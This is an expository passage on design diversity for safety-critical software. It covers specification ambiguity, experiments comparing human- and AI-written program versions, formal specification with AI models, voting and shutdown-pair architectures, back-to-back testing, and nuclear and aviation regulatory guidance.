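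Human teams can ask about unclear passages, but the answers can make the teams less independent. In NASA's twenty-program experiment, teams asked an average of about 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the later Iowa and Rockwell experiment. Littlewood and Strigini warn that sending every answer to every team can spread one programmer's view of the problem. They also report that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because, on an earlier aircraft project, such exchanges had "irreparably undermined" the independence of three teams. They suggest Boeing may have drawn the wrong conclusion, since the questions presumably improved the requirements and therefore every version.

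AI generators may not ask about ambiguities in a specification. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, found that when a specification allowed several reasonable readings, Claude confidently picked one without mentioning the ambiguity. A maker can counter this by asking a model to list gaps and contradictions in the specification before any version exists, as Hickey did with the design documents.

### Three remedies

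Changing the form of the specification can mean any of these:

- **Several notations.** The maker expresses the same content in, for example, English and a table, and gives each version a different one. The hope is that programmers or models will misread them in different ways.
- **Separate specifications.** Two people or models each write a specification from the same needs. This can also catch omissions, because the two writers may forget different things.
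- **One more precise specification.** This adds no diversity, but it leaves less to misread.

If the customer asked for the wrong thing in the first place, none of the three will help.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish specifications that state properties of the output from those that describe operations. A specification for sorting could require the same items in ascending order, or it could describe repeatedly taking out the smallest remaining item. The second also suggests an algorithm, so programs written from the two specifications may use different methods. Changing the notation in this way is still milder than transforming the problem, as Dai and colleagues did, because both programs compute the same output from the same input.

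### One requirement in two notations

Suppose a customer asks for a boiler to shut down "when the pressure has been at least 100 bar for three seconds", and the sensor gives one reading per second. An engineer writes this as a table that counts high readings:

| Count so far | Next reading below 100 | Next reading 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count becomes 0 | Count becomes 1 |
| 1 | Count becomes 0 | Count becomes 2 |
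| 2 | Count becomes 0 | Shut down |

Another engineer writes a formula, where p(s) is the pressure at second s:

shut down at second t if p(s) ≥ 100 for every reading from t − 3 to t

The table requires three high readings, but only two seconds pass between the first and the third. The formula covers a full three seconds, so it requires four readings. A short rise in pressure separates the two:

| Second | Pressure | Version from the table | Version from the formula |
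|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 1 | 101 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 2 | 102 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 3 | 103 | Shut down | Carry on |
| 4 | 99 | Already shut down | Carry on |

Both engineers interpreted the sentence reasonably. If the customer meant three readings, a 1-out-of-2 pair still works because the version from the table triggers the shutdown, but if the customer meant four, the pair shuts the boiler down needlessly. The benefit is bigger if testers compare the versions beforehand, notice the disagreement and ask the customer.

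Suppose the customer chooses three readings, and the second engineer changes t − 3 to t − 2. The table and the formula then agree as long as every reading arrives. If a reading is missing, the table has no column for it, so the programmer must decide whether to keep the count or reset it. The formula covers only the readings that exist, so two high readings are enough to cause a shutdown.

Keeping notations equivalent therefore takes continuing work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers first have to define what counts as equivalent, since some systems need identical outputs and others only need outputs that serve the same purpose. Engineers then have to check that the specifications meet this definition, and repeat the check after every correction. An error in one translation gives one version a fault it would not have had with a shared specification.

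### Experiments with human programmers

John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis tested three specification notations in 1983. Programmers wrote 18 versions of a program in the same programming language, working from three specifications. According to Avizienis, one specification was in English, one in a semi-formal design language similar to pseudocode, and one in OBJ, a formal language that defines operations by equations. The same person wrote all three, so they could all have contained the same misunderstanding of the needs.

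Bishop reviewed this experiment and others and concluded that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by omissions and ambiguities. This conclusion does not show which faults came from English, the design language or OBJ, and it supports choosing a precise notation more than using several. Bishop thought projects would in practice use a single good notation unless they could show mathematically that different specifications were equivalent.

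The reactor experiment in which Bishop later found error masking also varied the specification's notation. Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986), in *PODS*, describe three programs for a system that shuts down a reactor when its power is too high. According to Simcox (1988) in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, a British safety body acted as the customer and wrote the original specification. The English team worked from it informally, while the other two teams translated it into a formal language called X-SPEC.

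| Team | Notation | Programming language |
|---|---|---|
| England | Informal | Fortran |
| Norway | X-SPEC | Assembly language |
| Finland | X-SPEC | Fortran |

After the programs passed their acceptance tests, the researchers compared the programs' outputs on about 600,000 inputs and found seven faults. Six came from the customer's specification and one from the formal specification. None came from the original coding, though the teams added two more faults while correcting the specification errors.

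Five of the seven faults each affected only one version, because the teams interpreted the customer's text differently. The other two affected both the Norwegian and the Finnish versions. These two teams used the same formal notation but different programming languages. The English and Finnish teams both used Fortran but shared none of the seven faults. Two shared faults are too few to establish a pattern, and Simcox does not say whether the fault from the formal specification was one of them. But they are a warning that a formal translation can preserve an ambiguity or resolve it wrongly.

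A follow-up project examined earlier English and Finnish programs, which contained 15 and 13 known faults. Of the 195 possible pairs of faults, about 80% failed independently or nearly so, almost 15% caused simultaneous failures, and 5% never failed together. Bishop connects most of the strongly correlated pairs to problems in the customer's specification, which led both teams to make the same mistakes even though they used different notations. The follow-up also found a fault common to the original programs, which had all passed an incorrect acceptance test and which everyone had considered perfect.

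Some evidence suggests that notation affects design. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1992 experiment that used equivalent specifications in different formal languages. Versions made from one of the specifications tended to share details that the other versions lacked, although the investigators could not find a direct cause. But Littlewood and Strigini saw no clear reason to believe that different notations improve reliability much more than separate development alone.

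### Writing specifications separately

Separate writers can compare their specifications before anyone writes a program. Ramamoorthy and colleagues tried this with two formal specifications. They checked mathematically whether the two were consistent and repaired the faults they found before programming began.

AI models make a second specification much less work to produce, but the evidence so far concerns finding faults. Five studies from 2026 had models write specifications or write programs from them, and none measured how often programs made from different forms of specification fail on the same inputs. A direct test would give one model an English specification for half its programs and a formal one for the rest. It would also need an oracle that doesn't come from either specification, because an oracle based on one of them would mark programs wrong for disagreeing with that specification.

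In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) had GPT-4o write two Alloy specifications in separate sessions, one from a library's documentation and one from its source code. Alloy is a formal language for describing sets and relations. It lets a writer define a property as a condition to check or as a fact to assume.

One of the two libraries was Flipper, which lets programs switch features on and off by name. The documentation guarantees that each name is unique, but the code that creates a switch never checks whether the name already exists. The specification based on the documentation included uniqueness as a condition to check, but the one based on the code treated it as a fact, so the tests generated from the code-based specification assumed that names were unique.

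| Source of the tests | Average number of tests | Found duplicate names |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, through Alloy | 8.0 | In all three runs |
| Code, through Alloy | 6.7 | Never |
| Documentation, without Alloy | 37 | Never |

The tests written directly from the documentation ran 68% of the code's branches but never tried to create the same name twice. Code that is missing a check has no branch for it, so high branch coverage cannot reveal the omission.

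Rashid and Malik think the formal notation helped by forcing the model to state the requirement as something testable. That is plausible, but they did not try a numbered list of requirements in plain English, which might have done the same. The result was different for the other library, Cerberus, which checks data against rules. For Cerberus, the specification from the code led to two useful tests that the one from the documentation had missed, and all 34 tests passed.

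For a maker who wants to replace an old program with redundant versions, the Flipper result is a reason not to derive the specification from the old code alone. If the old code lacks a check, the new versions would lack it too, whichever models wrote them.

### Five programs from one specification

Hickey's drawing program shows how a second version can expose gaps. Hickey used Claude Code to build five ports of the program in about 120 evening hours, in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python and for the browser. All five share one specification, about 23,000 lines of YAML, a text format for structured data. The specification is executable, meaning each port has an interpreter that reads it at startup and builds the panels, menus and dialogs from it.

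One gap concerned colours described by hue, saturation and brightness. A colour with zero saturation is grey whatever its hue, so the specification's author had not considered what should happen to the hue. If a user reduced a green's saturation to zero and raised it again, the Python and Rust ports produced red, while the Swift and OCaml ports restored the green. Hickey noticed this within an hour of testing the colour panel by hand and added a rule that ports must remember the hue.

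The same panel revealed four more gaps:

| What the specification left open | What the ports did |
|---|---|
| Whether to remember the other inks when black reaches 100% | Three of four forgot them |
| When to round a colour to a web-safe value | Two rounded only the displayed value, one rounded while the user was still dragging |
| When a dialog should take account of a newly typed colour | One of four went back to the old colour |
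| When to add a colour to the recent list | Two added every colour the user dragged past |

Under the corrected specification, several of these are coincident failures. For black ink, a majority vote among the four ports would have chosen the wrong behaviour. The disagreements helped because a person investigated them and decided which port was right.

Hickey estimates that a second version reveals most gaps of this kind, a third reveals some subtler ones, and further versions mainly confirm earlier corrections. The estimate is a developer's impression rather than a count, but it fits the calculation at the start of this section. If generators split evenly between two readings, a second version exposes half of the ambiguities, a third exposes another quarter, and a fourth exposes an eighth. Gaps that every port filled in the same way would have stayed hidden.

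The ports also shared a lot. The interpreter, about 12,500 lines long, began in Python, and Hickey reused it or had it translated for the other ports. A single fault in it could therefore reach all five. Claude kept notes from one session to the next, and new features passed from port to port in a fixed order. Hickey accepts that this weakens independence and presents the ports as a way of testing, not as a system that votes while running.

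### Can AI models write precise specifications?

More precise specifications are often formal, and recent studies disagree about how well AI models write formal ones. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models the description and a correct program for each of 164 short Python problems. The models wrote specifications in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct example (about 756 per problem), which a model had to prove, and reject ten wrong ones.

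The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed only 28% of the problems, and 22% of its specifications weren't valid Rocq. But the low score is partly due to how hard the proofs are. When the same model tried to prove that specifications written by human experts accepted all the correct examples, it succeeded for only 30% of them.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The study started with 110 working programs that had English comments and tests but no formal specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked side by side to write a specification and proof for each program. The verifier accepted at least one model's first attempt for 51% of the programs. With up to eight rounds of repair, the figure rose to 98%.

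The tests made this result more meaningful because Dafny checks each test against the specification alone, ignoring the program's code, so a specification that is too loose fails. Suppose a search function should return an item's position, or −1 if the item is absent. A loose specification might require only that if the returned position exists, the item is there. A result of −5 would satisfy this, so the verifier could not prove that an absent item gives −1, and a test for that case would fail.

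These models saw the code as well as the comments, so they could have described what the program does instead of what it should do, as GPT-4o did with Flipper. Tests protect against this only in the cases they cover.

### Proof moves the common fault into the specification

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, take precision as far as it can go. In their language, a person writes only specifications, and an AI model writes the program and the proofs. A specification for finding the largest number in a list would state that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The model must then prove, among other things, that:

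- for every permitted input, at least one output satisfies the specification;
- if two outputs satisfy it for the same input, they are equal;
- the program's output satisfies it.

The second proof fails if the specification is ambiguous. For example, if the writer forgot to require that the result is in the list, both 7 and 8 would be acceptable for the list 3, 7.

Together these proofs guarantee that any two accepted programs give the same output for every permitted input, so comparing their outputs can no longer reveal a mistake in the specification. If the specification is wrong for one demand in a thousand, each program has a PFD of 10⁻³, and so does any pair.

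For example, "shut down when the pressure is above 100 bar" is unambiguous. If the customer also wanted a shutdown at exactly 100 bar, every version proved to meet this specification will wrongly keep running at that pressure. With a vaguer specification, one version might have got it right by luck.

Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and to GPT-6 Astra in Codex. One described a Sudoku solver, one a compression program and one an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models met all 256 proof obligations, but their programs ran very differently:

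| Task | Fable, first version | Astra, first version | Fable, optimised | Astra, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 s | Over 900 s | 0.13 s | 47.8 s |
| Compress 4 MB of text | 0.91 s | Crashed | 0.63 s | 25.6 s |

Astra's compression program crashed because it ran out of stack memory. The proofs cover outputs but not time or memory use, so the versions could still fail differently in those two respects, and a 1-out-of-2 pair would have survived the crash. Ordinary performance tests would also have revealed the problem. Both versions depended on the same verifier, and a fault in it could let an incorrect program through in either version.

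Mistakes in the specification still have to be found. An AI model wrote the three specifications, and the researchers checked them by hand. The proofs can help when a mistake makes the specification contradictory or incomplete. While drafting a 4,088-line specification for Djinnlang's own compiler, Henniger and colleagues found that four proof obligations were impossible to meet because the draft was wrong.

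They therefore recommend stating the same requirement in several ways within one specification. In the boiler example, the writer could add that the output at 100 bar must be "shut down". The existing rule orders a shutdown only above 100 bar. If the specification also requires "carry on" at every other pressure, no output at 100 bar would satisfy it, and the proof that an output exists would fail before anyone built a version. The extra statement helps only if its writer doesn't repeat the misunderstanding behind the rule, which is a reason to have someone else write it from the customer's original request.

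## Combining the levers in a safety-critical system

The harm from a fault shared by several versions depends on how the maker uses them, so a lever can be valuable in one use and worthless in another. Three versions may vote, or two may form a shutdown pair (a 1-out-of-2 system). In *back-to-back testing*, engineers run the versions on the same inputs during development and investigate every disagreement, and may then install only one version.

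### One fault in three uses

Suppose the boiler's pressure sensor sends −1 when its cable breaks, and the specification requires a shutdown after any invalid reading. Versions A and B treat −1 as a very low pressure and keep the boiler running, while version C shuts it down.

| Use | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A, B and C | A and B outvote C, and the boiler keeps running |
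| Shutdown pair | A and C | C shuts the boiler down |
| Shutdown pair | A and B | Neither acts, and the boiler keeps running |
| Back-to-back testing | A, B and C | C disagrees, so engineers can find and repair the fault |
| Back-to-back testing | A and B | The versions agree, and the fault stays |

Two matching errors are enough to win a vote, while the shutdown pair fails only if neither version acts. Back-to-back testing can reveal an error if just one version behaves differently, but the testers have to try −1 as an input, and someone has to work out that C is right.

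The wrong circle in Ron and colleagues' experiment allows the same comparison with real programs. In 31% of voting trios, at least two versions have the mistake, so the majority is wrong when an input triggers it. Both versions have it in 14% of pairs, but all three have it in only 5% of trios. In every other affected trio, the versions would disagree as soon as a test triggered the mistake. About one random input in 2,400 triggers it, so 10,000 random tests have a 98% chance of including at least one such input.

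If two wrong versions give different numbers, the voter finds no majority and the system can stop safely. A lever therefore helps such a system even if it changes only which wrong answer a version gives, and not the inputs on which it fails. That lever doesn't help a shutdown pair, where the only dangerous error is failing to shut down.

A weak version can help outvote a good one, and in a shutdown pair its false alarms can stop the machine. In back-to-back testing, it mostly wastes engineers' time.

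Bishop warns that if a specification allows several correct outputs, voting on each value separately may give an inconsistent set even when every version is correct. Suppose three trains approach a station with two free platforms. Version A admits trains 1 and 2, B admits 2 and 3, and C admits 1 and 3. Each train gets two votes out of three, so the vote admits all three. The versions can avoid this by agreeing on a complete decision at set points, but every such point constrains the designs and may make them more alike.

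### Pairing human and AI programs

The maker can also have a person write one of the versions. Almeida and colleagues tested this with 1-out-of-2 pairs. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program did on the Factovisors problem, at an average PFD of 10⁻⁵.

| Pair | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Human and AI | 407 |
| Two human programs | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 119 |
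| Human and commercial AI model | 1,251 |
| Human and open AI model | 167 |
| Any pair, if failures were independent | 100,000 |

Pairing human and AI programs worked best overall, but the results depended heavily on the model. Pairing a human program with one from an open model did worse than pairing two human programs. The programs in every pair were also far from independent.

The figures are based on few failures. With 5,000 tests, a PFD of 10⁻⁵ means one failed test per 20 programs. Only 547 human programs were perfect on this problem, so the human pool could have contained only about 30 failed tests. A few different mistakes among those programs could have changed the order.

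On the 3n+1 problem, at a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁴, human–AI pairs improved on a single program by a factor of 6,342, AI pairs by 3,345 and human pairs by 168. When Almeida and colleagues drew pairs at random from all the programs, the factor was only 561. Random draws sometimes pick two human programs, whose failures overlap most, so the maker has to require one human program and one AI program.

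In some of the filtered 3n+1 pools, human–AI pairs failed together even less often than independent versions would. This is the negative covariance of Littlewood and Miller's model. Almeida and colleagues attribute it to people and AI models compensating for each other's weaknesses, but their clearest example shows only that the commercial models were better on one group of tests. On the 3,725 tests where the first number is larger than the second, human programs failed about 43% of the time and commercial models' programs about 2.5%. Negative covariance also requires the AI programs to do relatively badly where human programs do well.

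This problem also produces the deceptive ratio of over 2.9 million for human programs paired with open models' programs. At a PFD of 10⁻⁵, that is 29 times the ratio for independent failures. Almeida and colleagues attribute it to the human programs' reliability and to the weak models' scattered failures, which rarely overlapped with the human ones. But their method compares pools with the same average PFD, so the open-model programs left at that PFD should have been about as reliable as the human ones.

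The size of the pools suggests a simpler explanation. The 7,954 perfect human programs and 5,848 perfect open-model programs make over 46 million pairs. At that scale, a ratio of 2.9 million corresponds to about one shared test failure in total, and a second failure would have halved the ratio.

The human programs also date from before AI assistance became common, because Almeida and colleagues wanted human code without AI influence. A programmer who accepts an AI model's suggestions today may accept the same mistake the model makes in the other version. To get the benefit measured here, a maker would need a programmer who works without AI, or at least one whose assistant comes from a different model family.

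### Disagreement as a sign of error

Back-to-back testing can reveal errors without an oracle. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement. *Incoherence*, I, is the probability that two programs written separately by the same generator give different outputs on a random input. The error, E, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. If each input has only one correct output, every disagreement involves at least one wrong program, so

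I ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong) = 2E

If the programs disagree on 6% of inputs, the average program must be wrong on at least 3%. Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on error, because programs that all make the same mistakes never disagree, however often they are wrong.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks from the MBPP and HumanEval collections. They ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task and used reference programs to measure the actual error.

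| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Share of tasks with errors where programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error where no disagreement appeared | 19% | 5% |

Disagreement between the programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks with errors. But when the programs agreed on an MBPP task, almost one output in five was still wrong. Some of these errors may come from vague task descriptions or faulty reference programs, a risk that Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. Vague descriptions would still be a problem for a maker, because versions that all misread a description in the same way also agree perfectly.

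With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs identified 40% of the tasks with errors, comparing ten identified 72% and comparing fifty identified 81%. Raising the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 helped much less, increasing detection from 68% to 74%. Shared mistakes therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of tests. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%, but a higher temperature can also add new errors that are easy to detect. Since each comparison used programs from a single model, the experiment doesn't show how many more errors a second model would reveal.

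For a function with only two possible outputs, disagreement is directly related to coincident failure. Two wrong versions always agree, so if D is the share of inputs on which A and B disagree,

P(both fail) = (PFD_A + PFD_B − D) / 2

When two versions each fail on 5% of inputs, their failures overlap completely if the versions never disagree and not at all if they disagree on 10% of inputs. A lever that reduces this overlap without making either version fail more often therefore improves both the shutdown pair and back-to-back testing.

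Some tools for AI-written code use disagreement to choose a program automatically. The one that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, describe works in four steps:

1. A model writes 18 programs for the same task.
2. A *fuzzer*, which searches for inputs that reach new parts of a program's code, generates inputs from one of the programs.
3. The tool runs all the programs on these inputs and divides them into two groups by behaviour.
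4. It selects the most central program in the larger group.

The tool solved between 0.5 and 13.5 percentage points more contest problems than a single attempt. Repeating the same prompt 18 times worked slightly better than using 18 altered prompts when He and colleagues ran both methods three times. But the tool treats the larger group as correct, so it will choose a popular mistake over a rare correct answer. The fuzzer can also miss special cases that the fuzzed program has no check for.

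Safety engineers are better off investigating each disagreement than letting the majority settle it. In a rerun of the reactor experiment with English, Norwegian and Finnish teams, engineers analysed all three programs after every disagreement and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, a fault counted as found only if correct programs outvoted the faulty one. Testers found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. Bishop thinks the counting rule may explain part of the difference. The reactor team also retested after each repair, which exposed faults that earlier faults had hidden.

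### What regulators ask for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on this problem for decades. Preckshot's 1994 report for the NRC, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, proposed assuming that parts of a design fail together and then checking whether anything else would still protect the plant. Software diversity is one of six kinds in this method. The others concern people, designs, functions, sensor signals and equipment.

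NRC guidelines from 1996 relied heavily on labels. According to the National Academies, reviewers could assume adequate diversity if the programming language, hardware, function, signal and design team all differed, or if two systems performed the same function but came from different vendors. The closest AI equivalent, accepting any two model families without testing them, would have let the wrong circle through.

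Current guidance asks for more. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), reviewers can drop a common failure from further consideration on grounds of diversity if the applicant shows all of the following:

- Each diverse part can perform the safety function alone.
- The parts don't rely on common components, and the same cause can't make them all fail.
- They share no resource, such as memory or a power supply, whose failure could defeat the protection. They also share no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect them all.
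- Each part is reliable in the conditions where the plant needs it.
- Regular checks confirm that each part still works.

The rule on tools matters most for AI-written versions. A model that writes both versions would seem to count as a shared engineering tool, as would a shared harness or compiler.

An applicant who meets these conditions doesn't have to analyse that failure further, but gets no number to use in a reliability calculation. The NRC also warns that one existing method for scoring diversity has not been benchmarked, and that its score should not be the only evidence. Littlewood and colleagues similarly conclude that diversity brings some gain over a single version, but that the gain for a particular system is hard to assess.

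The NRC accepts testing in place of a second version if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is feasible only for very simple designs. It also accepts a backup that protects the plant through a different function, or an operator who can act in time. Reviewers must consider false activations as well as failures to act. For example, if emergency cooling starts only partly while the display shows that it has started fully, operators may take longer to respond than if it had not started at all.

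Nuclear regulators have begun to address AI. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out common positions of eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries. They state that these positions still apply when plants consider using AI, though this general statement doesn't single out redundant versions written by AI models. The task force also considers development tools that affect the reliability of the finished software, which would seem to include AI generators. It wants evidence about the product, the development process and staff competence. A maker using AI generators would have to work out what the evidence on competence should cover when no person wrote the code.

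The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory document *AC 20-115D* is based on the industry standard DO-178C, which sets objectives for planning, developing and verifying airborne software and describes the evidence that shows a developer has met them. The previous edition, DO-178B, includes dissimilar software among its architectural options, along with partitioning and safety monitoring.

In Airbus flight controls, as Bishop describes them, one computer monitors another that runs different software. If their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance, that pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. The handover doesn't require identifying which computer was wrong. But if both computers in a pair make the same error, their outputs still match and the pair stays in control.

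In Canada's CANDU reactors, two different computer systems each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism, so no voter compares their outputs. Ericsson used diverse software in a railway interlocking system, which prevents conflicting train movements. The system works with on/off values, so rounding differences can't cause false disagreements. Bishop considers railway interlocking a good use of N-version programming because the requirements are well established and there may be no functionally different backup.

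### Choosing levers for a particular system

The evidence on each lever varies so much between tasks that a maker has to measure its effect on the task at hand. A practical procedure is as follows:

1. Decide how the system will use the versions. For a shutdown pair, measure how often both fail. For a vote, measure how often the wrong output wins.
2. Prepare an oracle and a large set of tests without using the generators that will write the versions. Set some of the tests aside.
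3. Have the best available generator write several dozen versions with all settings unchanged, and record their failure vectors. Note the best single version and how often two versions from this generator fail together.
4. Change one lever and generate the same number of versions again. Compare mixed pairs with pairs from each of the two settings.
5. Keep the change if mixed pairs beat both kinds of same-setting pair. Then try the next lever on top of it, since the gains from two levers may not add up.
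6. Read the faults behind the remaining shared failures, repair them, and look for tools or libraries that the versions still share.
7. Test the chosen versions together on the tests set aside in step 2.

Suppose a maker does this for a shutdown pair, using models M and N, and the best single version fails four of 10,000 tests.

| Pair | Average number of shared failures |
|---|---|
| M twice | 12 |
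| N twice | 20 |
| M and N | 6 |
| M and N, different languages | 6 |
| M and N, different algorithms | 2 |

Mixing the models halves the failures compared with using M twice, but an average mixed pair is still worse than the best single version. The second language adds nothing, so the maker can drop it. Requiring different algorithms makes the average pair better than the best single version, which justifies the extra work.

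Starting with the strongest generator also makes diversity more useful. In Bishop's pessimistic calculation, a set of three voting programs is about three times safer than a single program if 90% of programs are fault-free, and 30 times safer if 99% are.

Before choosing the final versions, the maker should test the actual combinations that will run together, because a combination can perform much better or worse than average. In NASA's twenty-program experiment, the average trio failed about a quarter as often as a single program. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of trios masked every failure, but about a tenth of all trios reduced failures by 20% or less.

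Engineers repair any fault that the tests expose, so the failures that matter in use are the ones nobody has seen. Failure vectors from early, unrepaired versions can show which levers tend to separate failures on this task, but not how reliable the finished system is. If the final pair completes 10,000 new tests drawn from its expected use without a joint failure, the maker can claim with 95% confidence only that both versions fail together on fewer than about three demands in 10,000.
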